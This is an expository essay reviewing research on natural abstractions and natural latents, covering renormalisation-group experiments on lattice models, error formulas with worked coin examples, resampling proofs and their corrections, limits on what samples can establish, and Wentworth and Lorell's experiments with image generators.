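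A linear approximation can fail to distinguish a system that preserves information from one that destroys it. Suppose a point lies on an endless straight line, and its distance from a mark doubles at every step. An initial error of 1% in that distance remains 1% forever. Now suppose the point follows the same rule on a circular track one metre round, going round again whenever it passes the mark. An initial error of one centimetre exceeds the length of the track after seven steps, and the observer no longer knows where the point is. A linear approximation would treat the two systems alike because, within any short stretch, both double small gaps.

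Wentworth gave up on linear approximations and went back to theory. This led to *The Telephone Theorem*, which was meant to make information at a distance computable by solving equations for exactly conserved quantities, without averaging over all the noise. In September 2021 he believed he was very close to a program that could take in a low-level simulation and output its natural abstractions. When a commenter on the update asked for an experimental plan, he said he would post one when the time came and that the code would take much less time than the theory. His next test of this kind was the one with two clusters of stationary particles.

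### Block variables in lattice models

Meanwhile, physicists had been measuring something very similar for other reasons. They often simplify a system by dividing it into blocks and replacing each block with a few numbers, which is called coarse-graining. The renormalisation group is a set of techniques for repeating this to see which features of a system matter at ever larger scales. It works well only if physicists keep the right numbers, and they have usually had to choose them by intuition.

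Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, proposed a way to choose a system's large-scale variables automatically. Their method takes samples of the system's possible states and divides each into a block, a surrounding buffer, and the distant environment. A neural network computes a short summary of the block and is trained to maximise the mutual information between that summary and the environment. The buffer excludes short-range correlations. The method comes close to measuring information at a distance directly, and because it works from samples, it does not assume linearity or require derivatives of the system's dynamics.

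They tested it on the Ising model, a grid of "spins" that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. When the trained network summarised a block of four spins with one binary variable, it gave all four equal weight, so the summary recorded which way most of them pointed. Physicists have long used the same summary, known as the Kadanoff block spin. Koch-Janusz and Ringel then coarse-grained a 128-by-128 grid up to four times and used the results to locate the model's critical temperature, above which its spins lose their overall alignment, to within 1%. They also estimated an exponent that describes how correlations spread near this temperature. Their estimate was 1.0 ± 0.15, and the exact value is 1.

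The dimer model was a harder test because its large-scale variables look nothing like its parts. A dimer is a link between two neighbouring points on a grid, and every point must belong to exactly one dimer. This rule makes the arrangements behave like an electric field on a large scale. Physicists discovered this through a mathematical mapping that the network was not given, but the network's summaries still measured the field. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added pairs of spins that were strongly coupled to each other and to nothing else. These pairs formed a conspicuous local pattern but carried no information about anything far away, and the trained network gave them zero weight.

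These results support abstractability and, to a lesser degree, human-compatibility. The network arrived at concepts that physicists already had, but these are specialist concepts, unlike everyday ones such as chairs or trees. The experiment also provides some evidence against convergence. When a standard network of similar design learned to reproduce the dimer arrangements, without being trained to favour long-range information, it used completely different patterns of weights, which Koch-Janusz and Ringel described as orthogonal to the electric-field patterns. So two networks with the same data but different goals formed different variables. Wentworth could reply that such a small network lacks the general capabilities that his version of convergence requires.

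A related result gives learners a reason to prefer variables that carry long-range information. Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018) proved in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* that if a coarse-graining preserves all the long-range information, interactions between the new variables have no greater range than those between the original variables. A learner whose variables lost some of that information might also have to track interactions between distant blocks.

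In *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation*, Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues (2021) made the search several orders of magnitude faster and measured how information fades with distance. Below the Ising model's critical temperature, a block shared exactly 1 bit with its environment, no matter how wide the buffer between them was. This bit is whether most spins in the grid point up or down. It is approximately a natural latent, because it can be read from almost any sizeable block, and distant blocks share almost no other information. Well above the critical temperature, the shared information fell exponentially as the buffer widened, and soon reached zero.

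At the critical temperature, the information faded much more slowly, roughly as the buffer's width to the power −0.09. The best summary there depended on the spins along the edge of the block and largely ignored those inside. In Wentworth's linear mesh, by contrast, the summary at the border between regimes was much smaller than the boundary. A single binary summary can't show how many numbers the critical Ising model would need, but the result suggests that his argument from the critical point may not extend beyond linear systems.

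A companion paper by the same team, *Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information* (2021), studied dimers that prefer to line up in parallel. At low temperatures the dimers settle into one of four striped patterns, and distant regions shared exactly 2 bits, enough to identify the pattern. The summary consisted of two binary variables, which can't hold more than 2 bits, so this figure alone doesn't rule out further shared information, though the team had a separate procedure for finding the best number of variables. At high temperatures the summaries again measured electric fields. As a check, the team used a pair of learned summaries to estimate how quickly a correlation fades with distance, and obtained an exponent of 1.00037, where theory predicts 1.

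Repeated runs at low temperature did not always produce the same two variables. The team found several pairs, all of which identified the four patterns perfectly but labelled them differently. Each pair divided the same information differently between its two variables, just as a gear's speed and temperature contain the same information as their sum and difference. The pairs fell into a few distinct types, which is consistent with discreteness, but the variables had to be binary, and that restriction may have excluded intermediate versions. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's network had mixed its variables more freely, with one measuring the vertical electric field and another the sum of the vertical and horizontal fields.

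### Irregular systems and larger summaries

The method works best in homogeneous systems, as *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) points out in a review of this research. In a regular grid, every block resembles the others, so one rule can summarise them all. Most of the world is less regular, but *Compression theory for inhomogeneous systems* (Gökmen, Biswas and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to irregular networks by learning a separate summary for each type of neighbourhood.

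Gökmen and colleagues' main example was the dimer model on a quasicrystal, a tiling of squares and rhombuses that never repeats exactly. They added binary digits to the summaries until the shared information stopped increasing. Blocks centred on a point with eight connections needed four digits, and blocks centred on a point with three needed two. Four digits allow 16 codes, but the trained network used only eight, all equally often. These eight codes formed a cycle, and each corresponded to one of the eight directions leading out of the central point.

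The clock hands in neighbouring blocks paired up much as dimers do, so the large-scale system followed a version of the small-scale rules. Researchers had conjectured this self-similarity but had not been able to demonstrate it. The quasicrystal is therefore a better test than the Ising model, where the right answer was already known before the network found it. The result is also evidence that useful summaries exist in systems where human intuition struggles, although a never-repeating tiling still has far more order than a forest or a city.

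Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality*, measured the size of the summary more directly. They trained neural networks to compress two parts of a system into lists of numbers while preserving the information the parts share. They gave the networks more numbers than necessary and then calculated how many were really in use, from the singular values of the covariance between the two lists:

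d = (Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ².

If four singular values are equal and the rest are zero, d is 4. In tests on artificial data where d was known, the method usually recovered the correct value. Gulati and colleagues also showed that a common type of estimator, which compares the two summaries by simple multiplication, tends to overestimate d.

They applied the method to Ising grids with sides of 13 to 133 spins, each split diagonally into two halves. Near the critical temperature, spins form patches that tend to point the same way, and the number of patches along the dividing line should determine how much information the two halves share. The results matched this prediction. The size of the summary depended on the ratio of the grid's side to the typical width of a patch, and grids of all sizes fell on the same curve. A summary that grows with the length of the boundary has no fixed size, but it becomes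 a smaller fraction of the system as the system grows. Because the two halves touch, the experiment measures information across a border, and a buffer between them would probably have made the summary much smaller.

Gulati and colleagues also analysed videos of swinging pendulums, using two past frames to predict two future ones. For a single pendulum, the method found two dimensions, corresponding to its angle and speed. For a double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the end of the first and moves chaotically, it found four, as physics predicts. Chaos destroys little information in the short time between consecutive pairs of frames. Over a much longer interval, only the total energy of an ideal frictionless double pendulum would remain predictable, so the method should find one dimension instead of four. Measuring that change would test Wentworth's account of how chaos produces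 abstractions, in a system simple enough to simulate on a laptop.

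## Checking from data whether a variable is a natural latent

A block variable that carries a lot of long-range information may still have a large mediation or redundancy error. An experimenter who knows the joint probabilities of the parts can calculate both errors exactly, but estimating them from only samples is much harder.

### Formulas for the two errors

For a candidate Λ over two parts, the mediation error is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the information that the parts still share for someone who knows Λ. For n parts, the definition that Wentworth and Lorell use works out as

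ε_med = Σ H(Xⱼ|Λ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ|Λ).

The sum is the uncertainty that an observer who knows Λ would have if the parts were otherwise unrelated. The last term is the observer's actual uncertainty, which is smaller if the parts depend on each other in ways that Λ doesn't explain.

There are two versions of the redundancy error. In a draft of March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell required only that an observer could ignore any one part without losing information about Λ. The error for part j is then

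I(Λ;Xⱼ|X₋ⱼ),

where X₋ⱼ stands for all the other parts. For example, hiding one pixel of a photograph doesn't hide the colour of the bicycle in it. By September 2025 they had adopted the condition introduced at the start, which gives the stricter error

H(Λ|Xⱼ).

This is the average number of extra bits that someone who has seen only part j needs to specify Λ. Adding an unrelated coin toss to a natural latent leaves the first error unchanged but raises the second by 1 bit, so the stricter version excludes candidates padded with random noise. The redundancy errors below use the stricter version, measured from whichever part reveals less about Λ.

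An experimenter has to round a continuous variable such as temperature first, because an exact real number takes infinitely many bits to specify. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an essay on the stricter version, therefore treats the bias of a die as a natural latent only "to reasonable precision". Finer rounding increases the redundancy error, so the experimenter should choose the precision before looking at the result.

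### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.1 or 0.9, and the two biases are equally likely. Someone flips it twice, and each flip is one part of the system. The calculations need the entropy of a yes/no variable that has probability p of being "yes":

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The simplest candidate is a constant. It contains no information, so it can be determined from either flip and has no redundancy error. Its mediation error is all the information the flips share. The flips match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so seeing the first reduces uncertainty about the second from 1 bit to h(0.18) = 0.680 bits. The mediation error is therefore 1 − 0.680 = 0.320 bits.

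A copy of the first flip has no mediation error, because it determines that flip completely. Its redundancy error is 0.680 bits, the uncertainty that remains about the first flip after seeing only the second.

The true bias also has no mediation error, since the flips are independent given the bias. After one flip, an observer can be 90% sure of the coin's bias, which leaves h(0.1) = 0.469 bits of redundancy error. The constant has the lowest total error of the three candidates, even though the bias generates the flips.

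Now suppose each part is a chunk of three flips. All three match with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73, and the odds are then 729 to 1 in favour of one bias, leaving 0.015 bits of uncertainty. Otherwise the flips split two to one, the odds are 9 to 1, and 0.469 bits remain. The average is

0.73 × 0.015 + 0.27 × 0.469 = 0.138 bits.

The table gives the errors in bits for both chunk sizes. It includes a majority vote over the first chunk, because an experimenter can compute the vote from the flips but can't observe the bias directly.

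| Candidate | One flip: mediation | One flip: redundancy | Three flips: mediation | Three flips: redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.320 | 0 | 0.750 | 0 |
| Copy of the first chunk | 0 | 0.680 | 0 | 1.520 |
| Majority of the first chunk | 0 | 0.680 | 0.034 | 0.284 |
| True bias | 0 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.138 |

With longer chunks, the bias becomes a better candidate, while the constant and the copy become worse. Longer chunks share more information, which the constant omits, and contain more accidental detail, which the copy includes. With five flips in each chunk, the redundancy error of the bias falls to 0.043 bits.

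An experimenter who finds no natural latent may have divided the system into parts that are too small. For example, you can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog, but you can tell from a paw.

A small error also needs something to be compared with. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen point out that a constant and a copy are available for any pair of parts. There is therefore always a candidate with a total error of

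min[I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂), H(X₂|X₁)].

A candidate is interesting only if it does much better than this baseline. The bias does no better than the baseline of 0.320 bits with single flips, but does much better than the baseline of 0.750 bits with three flips. A reader of the essay gave a clearer example, in which two random strings of 2k bits have the same first half and unrelated second halves. The baseline is k bits, however large k is, but the shared half is a natural latent with zero error.

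### What small errors guarantee about translation

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about two learners also holds approximately. Suppose learner A's variable has a redundancy error of at most ε_red from each of two parts, and learner B's has a mediation error of ε_med between the same parts. If the learners make the same predictions about those parts, then

H(Λ_A|Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Someone who knows B's variable therefore needs at most that many extra bits, on average, to work out A's.

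In the coin example, suppose A uses the bias and B uses any variable with no mediation error. With single flips, B's variable is guaranteed to leave at most 2 × 0.469 = 0.938 bits of uncertainty about the bias. The bias has only 1 bit of entropy, so this guarantees almost nothing. The limit falls to 0.275 bits with three flips and 0.086 bits with five.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a similar case in which the coin could have any bias between 0 and 1, and each part is a batch of 1,000 flips. The variable is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. After seeing the second batch, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this variable remain, mostly because the coin is occasionally close to fair. By the theorem, at most about 0.12 bits remain for anyone who knows the exact bias. They warn that their limit becomes looser as the number of parts grows, and recommend combining many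 small parts into two or three large ones.

The condition that the learners make the same predictions is fragile. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers two million-bit strings that are either identical, in which case the whole string is a natural latent, or independent, in which case only a constant is. Suppose learner A is almost certain that the strings are identical and learner B is almost certain that they are independent, but each gives the other's view a one-in-a-million chance.

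Each learner then has an approximate natural latent with an error of about 1 bit, but A's contains a million bits and B's contains none. Yet the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions is only about 20 bits. KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from one distribution with a code designed for another. Twenty bits is tiny compared with a million, but it isn't small in practice, because one look at the strings would show which learner was right. An experimenter comparing two networks should therefore check that their predictions differ by much less than a bit, not just that the difference is small relative to the size of the data.

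### Finding candidates by resampling

The formulas can only test a variable that someone has already proposed. Resampling can find the information that many parts share without such a candidate. An experimenter starts with one observed state of the system and replaces a randomly chosen part with a draw from that part's distribution given all the others. After many repetitions, only information that other parts could restore remains.

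*What is it that makes the concept of "pencil" a good abstraction?* illustrates this with a collection of genomes. If every genome begins with ATGAA, each replacement will too. If about 10% of them have a certain mutation, a replacement will have it about 10% of the time, whether or not the discarded genome did. Repeated replacement therefore preserves the common sequence and the frequency of the mutation, but gradually erases the details of individual genomes.

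Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling, and they normally want its samples to quickly become independent of the starting point. Chan, Lang and Jenner observe in *Natural Abstractions* that the aim here is the reverse, because information that many parts share makes this dependence fade slowly. They add that resampling one part at a time preserves anything that even two parts have in common. An experimenter therefore has to resample several parts at once to find information that is present in many.

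Suppose an experimenter alternately redraws the two single flips of the biased coin, each conditional on the other. Every redraw multiplies the correlation with the starting flip by 0.64, so after ten redraws only 0.01 is left. With three flips per chunk the factor is 0.90, and after ten redraws the best summary of the chunk still has a correlation of 0.34 with its starting value. Neither chunk size has an exact natural latent, so information about the starting flips eventually fades in both cases, but at different rates. The experimenter therefore has to choose how many redraws to make and how much correlation must remain for the information to count as preserved.

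*Calculating natural latents via resampling* avoids the repetition. It redraws every part once, simultaneously, given the original values of all the others, and uses the full set of redrawn parts as the candidate. Intuitively, the redrawn parts keep what the originals shared and replace everything else with fresh noise. For three or more parts, the essay proves that this candidate's errors are at most a fixed multiple of any other candidate's. Large errors therefore rule out a good natural latent, which a failed search by other methods cannot do.

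The essay includes a numerical check with 24 noisy measurements of one hidden number. The noise had half the standard deviation of the hidden number. The hidden number had no mediation error, and using one measurement in place of all 24 lost 2.139 bits of information about it. The resampled candidate had a mediation error of 0.001 bits and a corresponding loss of 2.131 bits. Ignoring one measurement and keeping the other 23 lost only 0.03 bits. Chunking also helps here, since by the same formula, dividing the measurements into two batches of 12 would cut the loss from 2.139 bits to about 0.49.

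One of the essay's authors later commented that they don't expect most people to look for natural latents this way. The usual method is to find a promising signal by any means that works, then check both conditions. Researchers have also taken this approach with image-generating networks.

### Does resampling preserve redundancy?

Resampling is also useful in proofs. When a variable Λ approximately satisfies the weaker redundancy condition, two parts, X₁ and X₂, contain nearly the same information about it. Replacing Λ with a new variable drawn using X₂ alone makes one of the two redundancy errors exactly zero, because X₁ adds no information about the new variable once X₂ is known. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which they believed proved that the other error grows at most ninefold.

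About two months later, Harwood and Gillen found that the proof was wrong. It scaled all the errors down until they were tiny, then replaced the KL divergence with an ordinary squared distance. This is a good approximation only if the two distributions give every outcome nearly the same probability, and the scaling step doesn't ensure that. Harwood and Gillen also found a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold, then others in which it grew without limit.

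In the counterexamples, one outcome has nearly all the probability, and very rare outcomes cause the problem. The KL divergence weights each outcome by its probability under the original distribution, so a large mismatch on a rare outcome adds little to it. If resampling makes that outcome much more common, the same mismatch adds a lot. Lorell and Wentworth had seen similar cases in their numerical searches but had attributed them to rounding errors. An estimate based on samples would be even more likely to miss such cases, because the sample might not contain the rare outcomes at all.

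Lorell published a fix at the end of October 2025, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, so an outcome that is rare in only one of them still contributes to the divergence. By this measure, each error after resampling is at most five times the sum of the original errors, for both mediation and redundancy. Resampling therefore approximately preserves both conditions, but not when the errors are measured by KL divergence, as in the formulas above.

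The failed proof had been a step towards a larger result, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the claim that whenever some variable approximately satisfies mediation and the weaker redundancy condition, another variable approximately satisfies mediation and the stricter one. The claim matters for experiments because the weaker version is easier to look for. An experimenter can search a dataset for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two.

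A reader suggested temperature, a fogged mirror and goose pimples as an example. Someone who knows whether the mirror is foggy learns little more about the temperature from whether they have goose pimples, but neither observation determines the temperature exactly. The stricter natural latent would be something like "cold enough to fog the mirror", if goose pimples appear at about the same temperatures as the fog.

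Harwood and Gillen spent months trying to prove or refute the larger result. In their numerical searches over small systems, the total error of the best stricter candidate was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best weaker one. Lorell proved the result in August 2026 in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, using AI models to write a proof that the program Lean could check. His proof allows the total error to grow by a factor of 1,771. Within weeks, other contributors reduced this factor to 96 and showed that it must be at least 1.948.

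A factor of 96 is still too large for most experiments. If a variable has a total error of 0.01 bits by the weaker standard, the theorem guarantees that some variable meets the stricter standard with an error of at most 0.96 bits, which is about as much information as a yes/no variable can contain. If the true factor is close to 2, as the searches suggest, the limit would be about 0.02 bits.

### Networks trained to extract common information

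Resampling requires the probability of each part given the others, which is rarely available for images or sound. A neural network can instead learn from examples what two sources have in common. For this purpose Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, used a definition of common information that predates natural latents by decades:

C(X₁;X₂) = max H(z), where z = f(X₁) = g(X₂).

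The variable z is the most informative variable that can be computed exactly from either source alone, so it has no redundancy error. Its mediation error is I(X₁;X₂) − H(z), the information that the sources share beyond z. An exact natural latent exists only if this difference is zero.

The exact definition is fragile. Two flips of the biased coin share 0.320 bits, but their common information is zero because no non-constant function of the first flip always equals a function of the second. Kleinman and colleagues relaxed the definition to allow z to be random, as long as both sources imply the same probabilities for it. The relaxed version is also easier to optimise with neural networks.

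They used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the input from them. Theirs receives two images at once and has separate slots for common information and for information unique to each image. Training penalises three things:

- errors in reconstructing either image;
- disagreement between the common information computed from the first image and from the second;
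- the amount of information stored, with a higher price for the unique slots.

Without the higher penalty on the unique slots, the network could put everything in them and leave the common slots empty. Kleinman and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible network trained in this way will separate common from unique information. They also showed that the common information matches the shared factors that generated the images when the shared and unique factors are independent of one another and each image contains enough information to recover its own factors.

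They tested the method on pairs of computer-generated images that met these conditions. In one set, the two images showed an object of the same shape and size in a room seen from the same angle, but the colours of the floor, wall and object varied independently. In the other, the two images showed a flat shape that was identical except for its position, which varied independently. In both sets, the network put the factors that varied independently in the unique slots and the rest in the common ones.

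This shows that a network can find shared variables in high-dimensional data without labels. It is weaker evidence about natural latents in the world, because the experimenters built the images to have a clean set of shared factors. With ordinary photographs, the common slots would also contain something, and someone would still have to check whether it mediates between the images. If the unique slots of the first image helped predict those of the second, the common slots would have missed something the images share.

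The method also doesn't separate the common factors from one another. Kleinman and colleagues' theorem covers the common information only as a whole, and they note that the same colour can be described by its red, green and blue components or by hue, saturation and brightness. The experiment therefore gives evidence about redundancy but not about discreteness.

*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* suggests a simpler training objective: maximise Σ I(Xⱼ;Λ) while keeping H(Λ) small. The result depends heavily on how these two aims are balanced. With three flips per chunk, the coin's bias has an entropy of 1 bit and scores 1.72 on the sum, while a copy of the first chunk has an entropy of 2.27 bits and scores 3.02. Without a penalty on entropy, the copy therefore beats the bias, and a copy of both chunks scores higher still. The bias scores higher than the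 first-chunk copy only in information per bit stored, at 1.72 against 1.33. With one flip per chunk, it scores lower even on that measure, at 1.06 against 1.32.

### How much samples can establish

Redundancy is the easier of the two conditions to confirm. An experimenter can train a network to predict Λ from one part, Xⱼ, and measure its average loss in bits on new data. Apart from sampling error, this loss can't be lower than H(Λ|Xⱼ), so a low loss shows that the redundancy error is low.

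Mediation has no such shortcut, because its error is a difference between two uncertainties:

I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = H(X₁|Λ) − H(X₁|X₂,Λ).

If a network predicts the first part better from Λ and the second part together than another network does from Λ alone, that suggests Λ is missing some of the information the two parts share. But if the two networks do equally well, a better network might still have found a connection between the parts that Λ doesn't capture.

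Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no statistical test can avoid this difficulty. Suppose Λ is continuous and, whenever the parts are independent given Λ, a test wrongly reports a dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution. Then the test will detect a real dependence at most 5% of the time, regardless of the type of dependence or the sample size. Intuitively, the distant decimal places of Λ could contain exactly the information that would make the parts independent, and no finite sample can rule this out.

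The theorem doesn't apply if Λ has only a few possible values. For a coin with two possible biases, an experimenter can group the samples by bias and run an ordinary independence test on each group. The theorem also doesn't apply if the experimenter already knows how one of the parts depends on Λ, which may be true in a simulation. For other cases, Shah and Peters propose predicting each part from Λ and checking whether the prediction errors are correlated. This works if the predictions are reasonably accurate, but it can miss dependences that don't produce a correlation, such as two errors that tend to be large at the same time but have unrelated signs.

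When the parts are high-dimensional, it may also be impossible to detect the information they share from a sample. Suppose each part contains a random 40-bit code, and a fixed but arbitrary lookup table links the first code to the second. The parts share 40 bits of information, but 1,000 samples are unlikely to contain the same code twice, so the pairs look exactly like unrelated random numbers.

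Samples can't certify a large amount of shared information either. Suppose the two codes are always identical, and again none appears twice in 1,000 samples. There may be 2⁴⁰ codes in use, or only a million, since a million equally common codes would produce no repeats about 60% of the time. With a million codes, the parts share only about 20 bits. In general, N samples can't certify much more than 2 log₂ N bits without further assumptions. No realistic number of samples could certify that the genomes of two oaks share millions of bits, but a biologist can easily conclude it by assuming that the oaks inherited their DNA from a common ancestor.

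These limits make chunk size a compromise. Larger chunks reduce the redundancy error but have many more possible states. A chunk of ten flips has 1,024 possible sequences, so a pair of chunks has about a million. If an experimenter counts how often each pair occurs, two unrelated chunks of fair flips will appear to share about 0.08 bits even after ten million samples. Recording only the number of heads in each chunk would reduce the samples needed from millions to thousands, but this assumes that the number of heads is the natural summary, which the check was supposed to test.

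### How the choice of parts changes the answer

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that the two learners divide the world into the same parts. The pair of particles from *Natural Abstractions* shows why this assumption matters, because the pair loses its redundancy under a change of coordinates. Suppose the two particles are both near +1 or both near −1, with equal probability, and each has its own random scatter with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the parts are the two positions, they share almost exactly 1 bit, which is the side the particles are on, and that side is a natural latent with practically no error.

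Now describe the same system by the midpoint c and the separation d:

c = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and d = x₁ − x₂.

If the scatter follows a normal distribution, c and d are independent and share 0 bits. The midpoint still indicates which side the particles are on, but the separation gives no information about it, so the only natural latent is a constant. Two learners who use different coordinates could therefore make identical predictions but disagree about whether "which side" is a natural latent.

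Less subtle changes to how the data is divided into parts have similar effects. If an experimenter records the velocity of one atom twice and treats the two records as separate parts, that velocity becomes redundant. This could easily happen with real data. If two camera images overlap, the random noise in the shared pixels will look like a natural latent. Merging the two particles into one part has the opposite effect, because there is no other part for it to share information with.

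A reasonable test would use a family of divisions chosen in advance, such as blocks of different sizes, at different distances and in different positions, or the same region at different times. Requiring a variable to pass under every possible division would be too strict, since even the bit shared by the two particles fails under a simple change of coordinates. There is reason to prefer divisions by location, because physical forces act mostly between neighbours and because eyes and cameras receive the world in patches. But a learner that receives only midpoints and separations would have no such reason to prefer dividing by the particles' positions.

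Repeating the check with blocks of different sizes and distances apart would show whether a result depends on one lucky division of the system. For a gas, the errors for temperature should be large when blocks are tiny or touching, but small over a wide range of larger sizes and distances. If a variable passes only for blocks of one size, it may well be an artifact of the division. The range over which a variable passes also indicates the scale at which it is useful.

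Different divisions of the system should also yield the same latent. If two divisions both yield good natural latents, an experimenter can measure how many bits of the first remain unknown given the second. A value close to zero for most pairs of divisions means that they yield the same variable. If each division yields a different variable, the system has no single natural summary, and we would have no reason to expect two learners that divide it differently to find the same one.

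## Looking for natural latents inside image generators

A trained image generator avoids some of the limits on sampling, because an experimenter can generate as many images as they like and calculate exactly how each pixel would change if the network's input changed slightly. Wentworth has looked for natural abstractions in such networks several times since 2022, at first alone and later with David Lorell.

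### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used small networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Wentworth wanted to translate features from one network to another trained on the same data. The networks' internals don't correspond in any obvious way, so he tried to use the images they shared as an intermediary.

He began with a classifier, a network that labels each digit. He found the directions in which a small change to its parameters would hurt its performance most, then calculated what small change to the training images would have pushed the parameters that way. In principle, the same change to the images would pick out a matching direction in another network, but a handful of images that the classifier got wrong, or only just got right, dominated all the effects. One commenter had expected a different problem, which was that if every image has the same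 blank background, a network can use any combination of background pixels as a constant, and nothing would make two networks use the same one.

Wentworth then switched to a generator, which turns a short list of numbers z, its latent vector, into a picture G(z). He took the singular value decomposition of the Jacobian of G(z) with respect to z, as he later did for clusters of particles. This splits the Jacobian into parts, each pairing a change in the latent vector, v, with the pattern of change it produces in the picture, u. A large singular value σ means the picture can easily vary in that way. He took two separately trained generators, found inputs that made them produce nearly the same digit, and compared their patterns u. The digit could vary in roughly the same ways in both generators.

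This is weaker evidence for convergence than it may sound. Suppose the second generator is a copy of the first, except that its latent vector is rotated by R. Its Jacobian is then the first one's multiplied by R, which leaves every u and σ unchanged and alters every v. The test would show perfect agreement whatever R was. Any two generators that have learned the digits well should pass, because the ways a handwritten 7 can vary are a property of the handwriting. Wentworth himself said that the experiment revealed little about the networks' internals.

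His other test came closer to the definition of a natural latent. He took separate chunks of the picture and calculated which latent directions each one responded to. If the hypothesis holds locally, chunks that don't touch should respond strongly to the same few directions and have little else in common. This is basically what he found.

For example, the top of a 7 might depend on its slant and the length of its crossbar, and the bottom on its slant and the length of its stem. Slant would then be a natural latent, since it can be determined from either chunk and nothing else connects them. The test could have failed, for instance if the top depended on only one latent direction and the bottom on only another, with a cosine of 0.6 between them. If the latent numbers are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the chunks in that case have a correlation of 0.6 and share 0.32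 bits of information, but no variable exactly satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

However, the generator's design guarantees part of the result, because a network with 20 inputs has at most 20 local degrees of freedom, whatever the world is like. Wentworth called the work rough heuristic testing and said he had not carefully derived the predictions from his theory.

In *The Plan* (2022), one of his yearly research reports, he wrote that the experiment on the generator had worked "quite well". He and Jeffery Andrade had also tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule, and that "basically did not work". He had written up neither experiment. A reader of *The Plan* asked which abstractions he had been looking for and how he had tried to calculate them. The failure is hard to interpret without those details.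 The Game of Life contains well-known objects such as gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, and a method that misses them is probably flawed.

### The complaint about missing tests

Chan, Lang and Jenner published their review a few months later. They found it worrying that Wentworth had run no major test of the hypothesis, though he regarded it as mainly an empirical claim. In April, September and December 2021, he had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. He acknowledged in *The Plan* that he had hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions in simulations by mid-2022, and didn't get them. He added that theory running ahead of practice can be a sign of it losing touch with reality, but he thought the gap was still too small to worry about.

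In *Natural Abstractions*, the three reviewers accept that experiments sometimes need theory first, but they doubt that two years of theoretical work had brought a major test much closer. They argue that researchers who directly study the internals of trained networks were already producing evidence on universality.

Wentworth replied that he ran experiments to find the right answers quickly, not to build an impressive case for other people. He said he already had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all of it in a form outsiders could assess. In his view the details remained open, and it was hard to know whether an experiment on them measured the right thing. He liked the experiments the reviewers had proposed and said his work on digits was broadly similar. One of the reviewers granted much of this, but warned of the opposite failure, in which people think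 about important problems for years and never produce a result anyone can use.

The reply is a fair defence of how Wentworth spends his time, but it gives other people no reason to believe the hypothesis, because only he can assess the evidence.

The theory of the time also made testing difficult. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent many hours questioning Wentworth about a theorem meant to identify what the parts of a system have in common. He found that it applied only to systems with infinitely many variables, and he could not derive a useful finite version. The theorem was supposed to explain concepts such as "window", but Soares objected that there are only finitely many windows. Such a theorem could not be used to predict the result of any experiment that someone could run. Wentworth agreed with Chan, Lang and Jenner that the lack of finite approximations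 was a real gap and said he was working on them. Natural latents, whose errors are finite numbers of bits, largely closed the gap at the end of 2023.

### The image editor

Wentworth and Lorell then spent three to four months trying to turn the new mathematics into a product. They set out to build an editor for a standard image-generating network, using natural latents inside the network as the controls. If natural latents match human concepts, each control should change something a person would recognise, in a way that looks natural. Users would notice immediately if it didn't, and their complaints would help improve the theory.

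The pair called their approach a "speedrun". At every step they tried the easiest and crudest thing that might work. They doubted this would be enough, but expected to learn something useful even if it failed. The editor did not work very well, and they learned very little from it. Wentworth later called the project a pretty major mistake.

He says that the editor did about as well as the experiment on digits, and that he judged it more harshly because he wanted more from it. With digits he was satisfied to "move any stuff in any natural way at all", but now he wanted to do things like "move one person's head".

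The second goal is harder in a way that matters for the hypothesis. In a picture of two people, a method that finds all the ways the picture can vary may return the sum and the difference of the two heads' positions, just as it might mix a gear's speed and temperature. One control would move both heads in the same direction, and the other would move them in opposite directions. Each edit might look natural, but neither control would move just one person's head.

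As with the meshed gears, the choice of parts might separate the two heads' positions. One person's ear, chin and hairline all carry information about the position of that person's head but little about the other's, so a search restricted to those patches should find one head's position alone. John Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, describes a similar approach of looking for components of a summary that are natural latents over particular chunks of a system. But someone has to choose the patches, and the right ones change from picture to picture. Choosing them requires knowing where the head is, which is much of the concept the editor was supposed to find.

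### Fluids, and a second image project

In 2024 the pair also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. Simulating every small swirl in a fluid takes a lot of computation, so engineers choose which summary statistics to track at each scale and write separate code for each one. Wentworth hoped that natural latents would supply those statistics automatically. Ideally, the resulting simulator would make all existing ones obsolete. The work had produced nothing notable by the end of the year.

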